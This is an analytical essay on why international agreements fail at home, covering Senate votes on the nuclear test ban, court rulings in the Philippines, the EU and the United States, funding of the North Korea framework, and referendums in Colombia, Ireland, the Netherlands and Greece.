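Lott said that the Senate had rejected the treaty on its merits. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* supports this claim by naming Republicans who voted no but were not isolationists, such as Richard Lugar, who regularly supported arms control. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) found that most Republicans still wanted the United States to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing.

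A senator could favour a voluntary pause in testing and oppose a permanent ban without contradiction. But the treaty let a country withdraw on six months' notice if it judged its supreme interests to be at stake, and Clinton had promised to consider withdrawing if officials could no longer vouch for US nuclear weapons. The ban was therefore less permanent than its critics suggested, though withdrawing would have done serious political damage.

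Kimball suggests that the test ban vote may have had more to do with Republican anger at Clinton over the Monica Lewinsky scandal than with nuclear policy. Senators voted largely along party lines, which supports this view. But in April 1997, 29 of the 55 Republicans had joined every Democrat in approving the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Clinton also supported, so party membership alone cannot explain why the test ban won only four Republican votes.

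Two things had changed since then. The House of Representatives had impeached Clinton, which made Republicans less willing to cooperate with him. There was also less time to negotiate. The administration had negotiated almost two dozen conditions with Republicans to win approval of the chemical weapons treaty, but Lott's timetable for the test ban allowed the Democrats only one amendment and left no time to assemble a similar package. The comparison does not show which change lost more votes.

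The White House could have begun lobbying senators for the test ban much earlier. Clinton appointed someone to coordinate the campaign for expanding NATO in 1998, but no one for the test ban, and serious lobbying began only after the Senate had scheduled the vote. Treaty supporters estimated that they needed to win about 15 of the 20 to 25 undecided senators, while Kyl had been lobbying Republicans against the treaty for months.

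Even a well-organised campaign might not have won ratification. American negotiators had wanted terms that would have appealed to moderate Republicans, including an easier exit after ten years and permission for very small tests, but gave them up because other governments objected. In Putnam's terms, there may have been little or no overlap between the versions other governments would accept and those 67 senators would accept.

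The timetable explains why the Senate formally rejected the treaty that October, but not why the treaty lacked votes. Later events suggest that the opposition had causes besides the timetable and dislike of Clinton. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, and the Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats, but he never asked for a vote. On balance, the lack of Republican support made approval impossible in 1999, and poor preparation let opponents secure votes against the treaty before the White House had seriously sought support for it.

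### Knowing the terms and controlling the date

The Clinton administration had much better information about the Senate's position on Kyoto than on the test ban. It knew the senators' terms for Kyoto from a resolution passed five months before the final talks, and it accepted a text that did not meet them. The failure to ratify therefore fits poorly with Putnam's idea that involuntary defection results from misjudgement. Clinton signed to gain influence over the rules and to show that he wanted an agreement. Other governments could also read the resolution, so they had no good reason to take his signature as a sign that the United States would ratify.

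The test ban is a more typical case of misjudgement. Its supporters knew that senators had doubts but did not know how many had already promised to vote no. They also assumed that a vote was better than none, and once they had agreed to one, they discovered that they could not stop it.

Controlling the timetable helped treaty opponents in both 1919 and 1999. Lodge delayed the Treaty of Versailles to give opposition time to grow, and Lott rushed the test ban vote so that supporters had no time to change minds. A minority that can block a treaty is even stronger if it can also choose when the vote takes place.

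### What an unratified signature still does

The Senate's vote did not cancel the American signature. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, and a future Senate could take it up again. As a signatory, the United States still had a duty not to undermine the treaty unless it made clear that it would not join. The State Department told foreign governments that it considered the United States legally bound, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Control to Suit a New World*. Kimball notes that the written promise Republicans demanded from Clinton might have weakened this position.

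Signing an agreement without ratifying it has more practical effect when the agreement only requires a country to refrain from something. The United States could respect the test ban by continuing its moratorium on testing, which needed no new law, and Bush kept the moratorium even though he opposed ratification. Kyoto required Congress or federal agencies to change how the country used energy, and signing it did not compel them to act. American emissions between 2008 and 2012 were on average above their 1990 level, while the Kyoto target was 7 percent below it.

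The test ban has never entered into force because its rule is much stricter than Kyoto's. All 44 countries it names as having nuclear technology must ratify it. According to CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the monitoring network, 188 countries have signed and 179 have ratified. The treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the required 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty in 1999, it would not have taken effect, because India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed it.

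Countries have built most of the monitoring network anyway. CTBTO (2025) reports that they had installed 301 of the 321 stations by June 2025. The organisation counts nuclear tests on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and it lists only North Korea as testing this century. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but not all, since the United States and Russia had stopped testing before it existed.

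A country can also revoke its ratification. Russia ratified the test ban in June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, though it remained a signatory. The number of countries that still had to ratify before the treaty could take effect rose from eight to nine. Russian officials said at the time that Russia would not test as long as the United States did not, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

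The restraint has since become less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he did not think this meant nuclear explosions (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). The administration has also declared that it will not ask the Senate to approve the treaty (Kimball 2025). It is debatable whether that declaration is clear enough to end the duties that come with the signature.

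In February 2026 American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would return to testing, with China and Russia as the standard. Tandon (2026) reported in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* that Yeaw gave no date and left the decision to Trump. The monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing that matched a nuclear test, but that it could detect only explosions of at least 500 tonnes of TNT. Yeaw replied that a treaty with such limited monitoring was "a fig leaf".

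*Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the Americans put the alleged explosion at about 10 tons, far below that limit. The alleged test is therefore the kind that opponents had warned about in 1999. Inspectors might be able to settle the question at the site, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which would require both China and the United States to ratify it.

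Russia has said it would respond if the United States tested. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Russia blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American arsenal, plans to carry out Trump's instruction before the end of 2028, according to an internal document that Kimball cites. On 30 September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear tests.

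## Can courts or legislatures undo an agreement already made?

Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban openly, by passing a law. An agreement can also fail because judges block it or legislators decline to fund it, even while every government that made it still formally supports it. The table lists four ways this happens.

| What happens at home | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A court forbids the government to sign | Philippine peace agreement, 2008 | A text without legal force |
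| A court annuls the domestic act on which the agreement rests | Data transfers from the EU to the United States, 2015 and 2020 | Foreign promises that no longer earn anything in return |
| A court finds that the agreement has no domestic force without a statute | American duties to Mexican prisoners, 2008 | A duty abroad that courts at home need not enforce |
| A legislature withholds laws or money | American promises to North Korea, 1994 to 2002 | An agreement in effect, with late deliveries |

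Courts are veto players that a negotiator can't easily plan around. Judges rule only if somebody brings a case, which may happen years after both sides have begun carrying out the agreement. A negotiator can ask a senator what terms he would accept, but the supreme courts of the United States and the Philippines generally don't advise on hypothetical agreements. A government may therefore be even less able to predict its judges' votes than its legislature's.

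### A peace agreement the government could not sign

For decades the Philippine government had fought Muslim rebels on Mindanao, the country's southern island. On 27 July 2008, after eleven years of talks, the government initialled an agreement with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) on a Muslim homeland. The two sides planned to sign it in Kuala Lumpur on 5 August, but on 4 August the Supreme Court ordered the government not to sign.

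The homeland would have had its own police, courts and civil service, and 75 percent of the revenue from its natural resources. It would have started from the existing Muslim autonomous region. Another 737 villages with Muslim majorities would have voted within a year on joining, and 1,459 more areas after 25 years. MILF leaders expected only about half of the listed villages to vote yes, according to *The Philippines* (2008), a briefing by Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts.

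Local politicians sued when they learned of the plan. In 2001, 98 percent of voters in the province of North Cotabato had refused to join the existing Muslim region. The province's leaders complained that the government had now put some of their land on the list without consulting them or publishing the text.

On 14 October the Supreme Court of the Philippines declared the agreement unconstitutional by 8 votes to 7, in *Province of North Cotabato v. Government of the Republic of the Philippines*. It gave two main grounds. Officials had not consulted the affected communities, although a presidential order on the peace process required them to, and they had promised something that the president did not control.

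The second ground concerned a clause postponing the parts of the agreement that conflicted with the constitution until the government had made "the necessary changes to the legal framework". The government argued that signing could therefore do no harm. The majority replied that, under the clause, the changes were certain to happen and only their timing was open. Only Congress and the voters could amend the constitution, so the president could recommend amendments but could not guarantee them. The judges contrasted this with a 1996 agreement with another rebel group, in which the government had promised only to recommend the terms to Congress. West Germany had likewise promised at Bonn only to "propose" its stimulus to the legislature.

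The clause was probably deliberate. Talks had stalled in 2006 and broken down again in late 2007 because the government insisted on "constitutional processes". The MILF rejected these because it thought the constitution favoured a centralised state. The judges would have allowed a weaker promise, but the MILF had already refused one.

Diplomats were due to witness the signing, and some would have signed too, but the judges held that this would not have made the agreement binding under international law. They relied on a ruling that a 1999 peace accord in Sierra Leone was not a treaty, even though foreign governments and the United Nations had signed it, because the rebels were not a state. They also considered whether a public promise could bind the Philippines by itself. In 1974 the International Court of Justice had held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear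 weapons in the atmosphere. The judges found that case different because France had addressed the whole world, while the Philippine government was addressing only the MILF. A promise that officials made only to an AI system would face the same objection.

After the order in August, three MILF commanders whom the leadership could not fully control attacked villages, and the army went after them. The fighting had displaced about 390,000 people by mid-October. Officials later put the total at 750,000 displaced and nearly 400 dead. Crisis Group attributes the renewed fighting to the court's order, but its chronology suggests the order worsened a conflict that was already growing. MILF fighters had ambushed soldiers on 25 June, and said afterwards they were impatient with the slow talks. On the day the negotiators initialled the text, other fighters moved into more than a dozen villages in North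 Cotabato.

By early September, before the court ruled, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo had also dissolved her negotiating team and announced that the government would not sign the agreement. The court ruled anyway, partly because a government could try to make a similar agreement again.

The next president's negotiators promised less. Under accords of 2012 and 2014, a commission would draft a law for the Muslim region and the president would send it to Congress as urgent. Nothing would take effect until Congress passed the law and voters approved it. Opponents sued again, but the court dismissed their petitions in *Philippine Constitution Association v. Philippine Government* (2016) because Congress was free to change the draft or reject it. Justice Antonio Carpio, who wrote that decision, had warned in his *Separate Concurring Opinion* (Carpio 2008) that the earlier agreement would have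 dismembered the country.

The MILF bore the risk of the weaker promise. In January 2015, 44 police commandos died in a battle involving MILF fighters, and support for the law collapsed. Congress adjourned in June 2016 without passing it. A later Congress passed a version in 2018, after the rebels had waited a decade since the first text. Most voters in the region approved it in early 2019, unlike in Colombia, where voters had rejected a peace agreement in 2016. In 2024 the court upheld the law but removed the province of Sulu from the new region, because most voters there had voted no.

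### Asking the judges first

In the European Union, the Parliament, the other main institutions or any member state can ask the EU Court of Justice, before an agreement is final, whether it is compatible with the EU's own treaties. If the judges find that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties change it or the member states change the treaties. In 2017 the judges objected to an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, and the EU had to renegotiate it. In 2019 they approved the investment tribunals in CETA, which Belgium had promised Wallonia it would ask the court to review.

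Asking a court to review an agreement before ratification reduces the risk that it will be annulled later, but it also gives opponents a way to delay it. On 17 January 2026 the EU signed a trade agreement with Mercosur, a bloc that includes Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Four days later the European Parliament narrowly voted, 334 to 324 with 11 abstentions, to refer it to the European Court of Justice, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs refer EU-Mercosur deal to European Court of Justice* (2026).

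Parliament had expected to vote on the agreement itself in the spring of 2026, but it must now wait for the court's opinion. Elcano Royal Institute's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court* says such opinions typically take more than a year, and Reuters' *EU lawmakers refer EU-Mercosur trade agreement to top EU court* (2026) suggests the delay could last two years. The close vote only roughly indicates support for the agreement, because some members wanted the legal check as a precaution.

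The referral did not prevent the EU from applying the Mercosur agreement provisionally (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026). CETA's tariff cuts took effect that way while national parliaments were still deciding. If the EU does the same with Mercosur, trade under the agreement will start even though opponents have delayed Parliament's vote, but companies will have to invest without knowing whether the judges will accept the terms.

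### Data transfers and the Schrems rulings

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it well enough. The European Commission can lift most of these restrictions for a country by adopting an "adequacy decision". The Commission did this for American companies in 2000 (Safe Harbour) and again in 2016 (Privacy Shield). Both times it relied on American promises about how companies and government agencies would handle Europeans' data.

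Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had just revealed how much of this data American agencies collected. The complaint reached the Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. The judges required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own, and objected that American authorities could read the content of communications on a general basis and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

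In July 2020, in a second case involving Schrems, the court struck down Privacy Shield too. It found that American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson the United States had created for Europeans' complaints was not independent enough and could not give binding orders to intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 companies were using Privacy Shield, and the court gave them no transition period. Many switched to standard contracts, which remained lawful only if the company sending the data checked that it would be safe.

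The Commission wanted to keep both arrangements, so these were involuntary defections in Putnam's sense. They were costly for companies, but they also gave the Commission an unusually credible constraint in the next round of talks, because no European official could waive the judges' standard. The United States then made concessions. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, in October 2022 President Joe Biden ordered new privacy safeguards for intelligence work, and his attorney general set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Schelling conjecture predicts this result, although the United States also had its own commercial reasons to restore the transfers.

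The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision in July 2023, and Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's lower court, the General Court, to annul it. The court rejected his case on 3 September 2025, as Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework* reports. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice. Baker McKenzie's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Still Business as Usual* says he is now arguing that the review court's judges lack independence and that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The arrangement was still in force in January 2026.

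The appeal may depend on which date the judges use to assess American law. The General Court used July 2023, when Biden was president. EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that the Court of Justice has previously looked at the situation at the time of the legal challenge. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees privacy in American intelligence work, so a later date would probably help Latombe. The safeguards rest on an executive order and a regulation, which Biden could issue without Congress's approval and a later president can revoke the same way.

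### The tariffs behind the trade deals

A court can also weaken an agreement that nobody has asked it to review. In 2025 Donald Trump imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. Many governments then made concessions in return for lower rates. In July, for example, the EU accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports after Trump had threatened 30 percent.

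On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the opinion distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which the law gives the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The ruling removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs, including a set of tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, as Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, and the "reciprocal" tariffs on almost all trading partners.

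The judges changed the tariff a country could expect without a trade deal, but they did not annul any deal. A government that accepted a 15 percent tariff to avoid 30 percent made a reasonable bargain, but it would have had little reason to concede anything if the tariff without a deal had been zero. After the ruling, it might want to reopen the terms or delay its own legislation.

The threat of tariffs remained, however. On the day of the ruling, Trump turned to a 1974 law that allows a temporary tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days, or longer if Congress agrees. Tariffs on steel and cars stayed in place because they rested on a separate national security law. The ruling improved trading partners' bargaining position, since the president would find new tariffs slower to impose or harder to keep, but a country that abandoned its deal could still face them.

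### A treaty duty that Texas could ignore

José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, although a treaty on consular relations required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated this duty towards 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, and that American courts must review their convictions and sentences.

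President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with the international court's decision. Texas courts refused, because under their rules Medellín had raised the issue too late. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with them in *Medellín v. Texas* on 25 March 2008. It looked at the wording of the treaties for evidence that the president who negotiated them and the Senate that approved them had intended them to become enforceable federal law automatically. The United Nations Charter says that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the government would act in the future, so American judges could not enforce the decision until Congress passed a law.

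According to the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?*, Chief Justice John Roberts and four colleagues held that neither the international judgment nor Bush's memorandum overrode the Texas rule. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result, and three justices dissented.

The Senate had approved every treaty involved by a two-thirds vote, but that did not make the promise enforceable. Congress could have passed the missing law by simple majorities, but a bill introduced in 2008 did not pass. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the international court had ordered a delay. The United States was still bound internationally, and in 2009 the court found that it had broken the order.

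State officials could have complied with the international judgment without a federal law. In 2004, Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 men, partly because of that judgment. In practice, each state could decide whether the United States kept its promise to the prisoners held in that state.

### Fuel oil for North Korea

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and the plant that could extract plutonium for weapons. In return, the United States would arrange for it to receive two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. North Korea would also receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. Both governments promised to move towards normal relations.

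President Clinton did not submit the Framework to Congress for approval. In a letter to North Korea's leader, he promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange for the reactors. If the project failed through no fault of North Korea, he said he would try to provide them from the United States, subject to Congress's approval. On 8 November, less than three weeks after the Framework was signed, the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress.

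South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the reactors, but the Clinton administration had to ask Congress for money for the oil every year. Each request was a new ratification in Putnam's broad sense. If Congress had a 90 percent chance of approving the money in any one year, and the years were independent, it would have only about a 43 percent chance of approving all eight requests. Real votes are not independent, since a legislature that has paid for several years may not want to waste what it has already spent. But a promise that needs money every year gives opponents many more chances to block it than one that needs a single vote.

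Congress never cut off the oil, but deliveries were unreliable. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), which bought the oil for the governments, depended mainly on its members' contributions. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that shipments were irregular for the first three years because KEDO did not always have enough money. It cites an estimate that the full annual amount, 500,000 tons, was 45 percent of the heavy fuel oil North Korea needed in 1996. That amount was due only from October 1995, after smaller deliveries in the first year. By the end of July 1999, KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tons, roughly nine-tenths of what North Korea was owed by then, at a cost of about $222 million.

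In October 1998 Congress was balking at $35 million for the oil, a small sum for the American budget, although General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported the agreement. Carnegie Endowment (1998) blamed ideological disputes. Congress also had reasons to hesitate because North Korea had fired a long-range missile over Japan that August, and American officials suspected that it was hiding a nuclear site under a mountain. Congress eventually approved the money with conditions, and inspectors found only empty tunnels at the suspected site the following year.

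Rising oil prices then made the promise more expensive. Based on GAO's figures, the oil had cost about $117 a ton, or $58 million for a full year's supply. The Congressional Research Service (2001) estimated the cost for 2001 at $100 million to $120 million. Partly for this reason, the Clinton administration reportedly considered replacing one of the two reactors with a conventional power station.

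The agreement collapsed in a different way. In October 2002 the United States disclosed that North Korea had a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The Framework's freeze covered the plutonium plants, but North Korea had also promised to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. In November KEDO decided to suspend oil shipments from December, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) describes as the Bush administration's first substantive response to the disclosure. North Korea restarted its frozen facilities and expelled the inspectors. By April 2003 it claimed to have nuclear weapons and to have nearly finished reprocessing 8,000 spent fuel rods.

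Late oil deliveries are a poor explanation for when North Korea restarted its plutonium plants. It kept the plants frozen through the years when deliveries were least regular and restarted them only after the oil had stopped. KEDO's member governments, rather than a vote in Congress, stopped the oil in 2002 at the Bush administration's urging. The administration then offered to discuss how North Korea could meet its existing obligations but refused to negotiate a new agreement.

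North Korea had a better complaint about the reactors. Workers poured the first concrete only in August 2002, a few months before the target date. The United States had kept most of its economic sanctions until 2000, and neither country had opened a diplomatic office in the other's capital. North Korean leaders may have started enriching uranium because they expected the Americans to break their promises. American officials dated the enrichment programme to the late 1990s, after these delays had begun. But the date fits deliberate cheating just as well, since a government that wanted a bomb and had frozen its plutonium programme would look for another way to build one. North Korea also caused some of the delays itself. In 1996, for instance, it landed commandos in South Korea from a submarine, and work on the reactors stopped for months.

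On the available evidence, North Korea's secret programme and the Bush administration's response to it explain the Framework's collapse better than Congress's reluctance to pay. The funding disputes probably weakened the Framework by giving North Korea reason to doubt that a president could keep a ten-year commitment. KEDO formally abandoned the reactors in 2006, with about a third of the work done.

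## What happens when voters decide?

Negotiators can't bargain one by one with millions of people who vote by secret ballot. They can only change the agreement to suit large groups of voters or try to persuade voters in public. When the Treaty of Versailles fell seven votes short in the Senate in March 1920, Wilson knew which senators had voted against it. The Colombian government lost a referendum on a peace agreement by 55,651 votes in October 2016, but it had no way to know which voters had rejected it.

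Voters can't attach reservations either, so a government that loses has to guess what they objected to. Separate objections can also add up to a majority. Suppose 20 percent of voters reject an amnesty for rebels, a different 20 percent reject a land reform, and another 20 percent reject giving former rebels seats in parliament. Each clause has 80 percent support, but 60 percent vote against the agreement.

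Some people vote No in a referendum to punish the government. In *Opposition Support and the Experience of Violence Explain Colombian Peace Referendum Results*, Dávalos, Morales and colleagues (2018) draw on earlier research to list further advantages of the No side. Unsure voters tend to choose the status quo, and campaigners find it easier to attack a complicated agreement than to defend it. But a No vote does not always preserve the status quo, because the other party to the agreement may offer better terms or walk away. The two campaigns often make opposite predictions about which will happen.

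### The Colombian plebiscite

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a left-wing guerrilla army, had fought the state since 1964. Valenzuela, in *Out of the darkness?*, puts the conflict's death toll at about 220,000. When the government and the FARC set the agenda for peace talks in 2012, they agreed that citizens would have to ratify the result, according to MOE's *Plebiscito de Refrendación de los Acuerdos de Paz 2016* (2017), a report by Colombian election observers. President Juan Manuel Santos hoped a popular vote would give the agreement legitimacy and protect it from later political disputes.

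On 2 October 2016 Colombians voted on a 297-page peace agreement with the FARC. The last two polls had put Yes at 62 and 66 percent. No won by 6,438,552 votes to 6,382,901, or 50.2 to 49.8 percent, according to the official count in the Registraduría's *Resultados plebiscito* (2023). Another 241,464 people cast blank or spoiled ballots, more than four times the margin. Only about 37 percent of registered voters took part, so each side received votes from roughly 18 percent of the electorate.

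Álvaro Uribe, a former president, led the No campaign with his party, Centro Democrático. They argued that guerrillas guilty of serious crimes would avoid prison, that the FARC would receive ten seats in Congress without having to win them, and that the agreement was too generous to demobilised fighters and too soft on drug trafficking. Uribe's approval rating at the time was 52 percent, and Santos's was 29 percent.

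*Voting for Peace* (Álvarez-Vanegas, Garzón-Vergara and Bernal, 2016) found that the agreement did best in poor, remote and rural areas and worst in the more developed centre of the country. Many of the places that had suffered most voted Yes. In Bojayá, where a FARC bomb killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in 2002, a priest said that residents had hundreds of reasons to vote No but had seen a chance to end the war.

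But areas that had experienced the war did not always vote Yes. In the department of Norte de Santander, Yes won 95 percent of the vote in San Calixto, which is in a region where the FARC had built local institutions and had some popular support. In the rest of the department, where people knew the group for kidnapping and extortion, Yes generally won no more than 40 percent. The vote also did not split simply between town and country, since Yes narrowly won the combined vote of the departmental capitals, by 2.97 million to 2.72 million.

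Dávalos and colleagues compared 860 municipalities with a statistical model that included party support, violence and the local economy. Past support for Uribe's party was the strongest predictor of a low Yes vote. Other things being equal, municipalities with more recorded victims per head supported the agreement more, although municipal totals can't show whether the victims themselves voted Yes. Party loyalty clearly mattered, but dislike of Santos is hard to separate from dislike of the agreement because Uribe's party had opposed the talks from the start.

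Turnout may have decided the result. Álvarez-Vanegas and colleagues point out that abstention was high in many areas that favoured Yes, and that local politicians had little incentive to get people to vote. They estimate that Yes would have gained 271,000 votes in the coastal department of Atlántico alone, nearly five times the national margin, if party organisers had worked as effectively as they did for Santos in 2014. A hurricane also kept some people on the Caribbean coast at home, though probably not enough to change the outcome.

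Before the vote, Santos had warned the war could resume if the agreement failed, while Uribe had said the two sides could renegotiate it. Uribe's prediction was closer to what happened. The FARC's leader said the group remained committed to peace, and the ceasefire held.

### A revised agreement without a second vote

Government negotiators consulted Uribe and other No leaders and took more than 500 proposals to the FARC in Havana. They announced a new agreement on 12 November, 41 days after the referendum, according to IDPC's *Colombia* (2016). Hoelker's *2016* (2016) reports that they had grouped the proposals into 57 topics and changed the text on 56 of them.

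Some of the changes were substantial, although the number of topics is a poor measure of how much the FARC conceded. ASIL's *Colombian Government Reaches New Peace Agreement with Rebels* (2016) lists new provisions on punishment, a duty for the FARC to disclose its finances, and a two-year limit for opening investigations. Colombia Peace (2016), a website that follows the peace process, also concluded that the FARC's leaders had made concessions on several key points.

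The FARC refused to let the government bar its leaders from elected office. DW's *Colombia, FARC rebels strike new peace deal* quotes Santos defending their eligibility by saying that peace processes exist so that rebels can give up their weapons and take part in legal politics. The FARC's future party also kept its ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms.

The two sides signed the revised agreement on 24 November. The Senate approved it by 75 votes to 0 and the House by 130 to 0. *Colombia's new peace deal* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2016) dates the final approval to 30 November. Uribe's party walked out, so nobody voted against the agreement. According to Crisis Group, the opposition was angry that it could not review the new text and had not won a few of its most important demands.

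The referendum improved the agreement from its critics' point of view. The analyst Cynthia Arnson told PBS that the No vote had given the government more power to insist on concessions. The Schelling conjecture predicts this, since the FARC could see that the constraint on the government was real. The FARC was also less able to refuse, because its fighters had begun to gather at agreed sites and would have found it difficult to return to war.

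But the voters who had given the government this leverage never got to judge whether the concessions were enough. The revised text might well have passed a second referendum, since Yes would have won the first if about 28,000 No voters had switched, but a second defeat would probably have ended the process. Santos instead took the text to Congress, where he had a majority. In December the Constitutional Court accepted that Congress could complete the ratification, whereas Philippine judges had blocked a peace agreement in 2008.

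Arnson also warned that the lack of direct public approval would make the agreement harder to carry out. Iván Duque, Uribe's candidate, won the presidency in 2018 and tried the following year to change the law governing the special court for war crimes. Congress and the Constitutional Court stopped him. A narrow Yes in 2016 probably would not have prevented this dispute, because Uribe's party would still have opposed the agreement. A large majority in a second referendum might have made Duque more cautious.

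### What other governments offer after a No

The Colombian government and the FARC were the only parties to their agreement, so they could rewrite it in a few weeks. A treaty among 27 or 28 countries is much harder to reopen, since every change may need ratification in all the others. *Non-cooperation by popular vote* (Walter, Dinas and colleagues, 2018) describes the dilemma that the other governments face. If these governments offer better terms, voters elsewhere may try the same tactic, but if they refuse, everyone may lose the benefits of the agreement.

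European governments have sometimes avoided the problem by adding promises or explanations without changing the treaty.

| | Ireland, 2008 | Netherlands, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the EU | EU association agreement with Ukraine |
| Vote against | 53 percent | 61 percent |
| Turnout | 53 percent | 32 percent |
| Response | Guarantees and one change to how the EU would apply the treaty | A decision stating what the agreement did not require |
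| Final approval | Second referendum in 2009, 67 percent in favour | Vote in parliament in 2017 |

The Treaty of Lisbon provided for a smaller European Commission, which would have left some countries without a commissioner at any given time. After Irish voters rejected the treaty, EU leaders agreed to use a power in it to keep one commissioner per country. They also gave Ireland legal guarantees that the treaty would not affect its control of taxation, its constitutional provisions on abortion or its military neutrality. Keeping the commissioner was a real concession. The guarantees mostly confirmed what the treaty already meant, but they addressed claims that had worried voters. These changes don't fully explain the Yes vote in 2009, because Ireland had also fallen into a severe recession between the two votes, which made EU membership seem more valuable.

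The Dutch referendum was advisory, and its result had legal standing only if turnout reached 30 percent. If one in five Yes voters had stayed at home, turnout would have missed that threshold. Prime Minister Mark Rutte still thought he could not simply ignore the result. In December 2016 EU leaders adopted a decision saying that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for membership, oblige countries to defend it, give Ukrainians the right to live and work in the EU, or require extra financial support from member states.

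The agreement had never contained those obligations, so the decision gave opponents little beyond a clarification, though it gave Rutte a reason to ask parliament for approval. It did not rule out closer ties later, and the EU made Ukraine a candidate for membership in June 2022. Unlike the Irish government, the Dutch government did not ask its voters whether they accepted the response to their objections.

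Voters can also reject an improved offer. Good Authority (2015) gives the example of Iceland, where voters twice rejected terms for repaying Britain and the Netherlands after the financial crisis. Both countries had compensated their own citizens who lost savings in a failed Icelandic bank. After more than 90 percent of voters rejected the first terms in 2010, the two countries cut the interest rate from 5.5 percent to about 3 percent, but about 60 percent of voters rejected the second offer in 2011. In 2013 an international court ruled that Iceland had not broken its obligations, which vindicated the voters who had preferred the risk of a lawsuit to the deal.

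### What Greek voters expected from a No

Greece held a referendum on 5 July 2015 on the terms its creditors had offered for extending its bailout, a programme of loans in return for spending cuts and economic reforms. Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras announced the vote only eight days earlier and recommended a No, which he said would strengthen his position in new negotiations. Opposition parties and European leaders said a No would force Greece out of the euro.

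Walter and colleagues surveyed 989 people by telephone the day before the vote. About 58 percent expected negotiations to continue after a No, 27 percent expected Greece to leave the euro, and 15 percent did not know or did not answer. Three-quarters wanted to keep the euro, as did 61 percent of those planning to vote No, so many No voters were not trying to leave it. An article published by LSE on the same survey reports that more than 90 percent of No voters expected negotiations to continue.

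After accounting for party support, views on the euro, age, education and occupation, the researchers found that someone who expected new negotiations was over 40 percentage points more likely to vote No than someone who expected Greece to leave the euro. They then used two methods to compare people who expected an exit with others who were nearly identical on the measured characteristics. Those who expected an exit were 30 to 32 percentage points less likely to vote No.

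These expectations had much more effect on people who wanted to keep the euro than on those who wanted to leave it. Among people who wanted to keep it, those who foresaw new negotiations were about 38 percentage points more likely to vote No than similar people with no clear expectation, and those who foresaw an exit were 23 points less likely.

These estimates don't fully establish that beliefs caused votes. Someone who has already decided to vote No, out of anger at austerity or loyalty to Tsipras, may find it comforting to believe that the creditors will give way. Comparing similar people can't rule this out, because the survey recorded beliefs and voting intentions at the same time.

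Events during the campaign provide a further test. On 28 June the other euro countries refused to extend the existing bailout, and the European Central Bank declined to increase its emergency support for Greek banks. The Greek government closed the banks and limited withdrawals. European leaders had already threatened a harsh response to a No vote, but voters could dismiss those threats as bluffs. The bank closure was more credible because it cost the creditors money too. A month before the vote, estimates of the next bailout ranged from €30 billion to €50 billion. By the time the two sides agreed on one in July, the figure had risen to about €90 billion.

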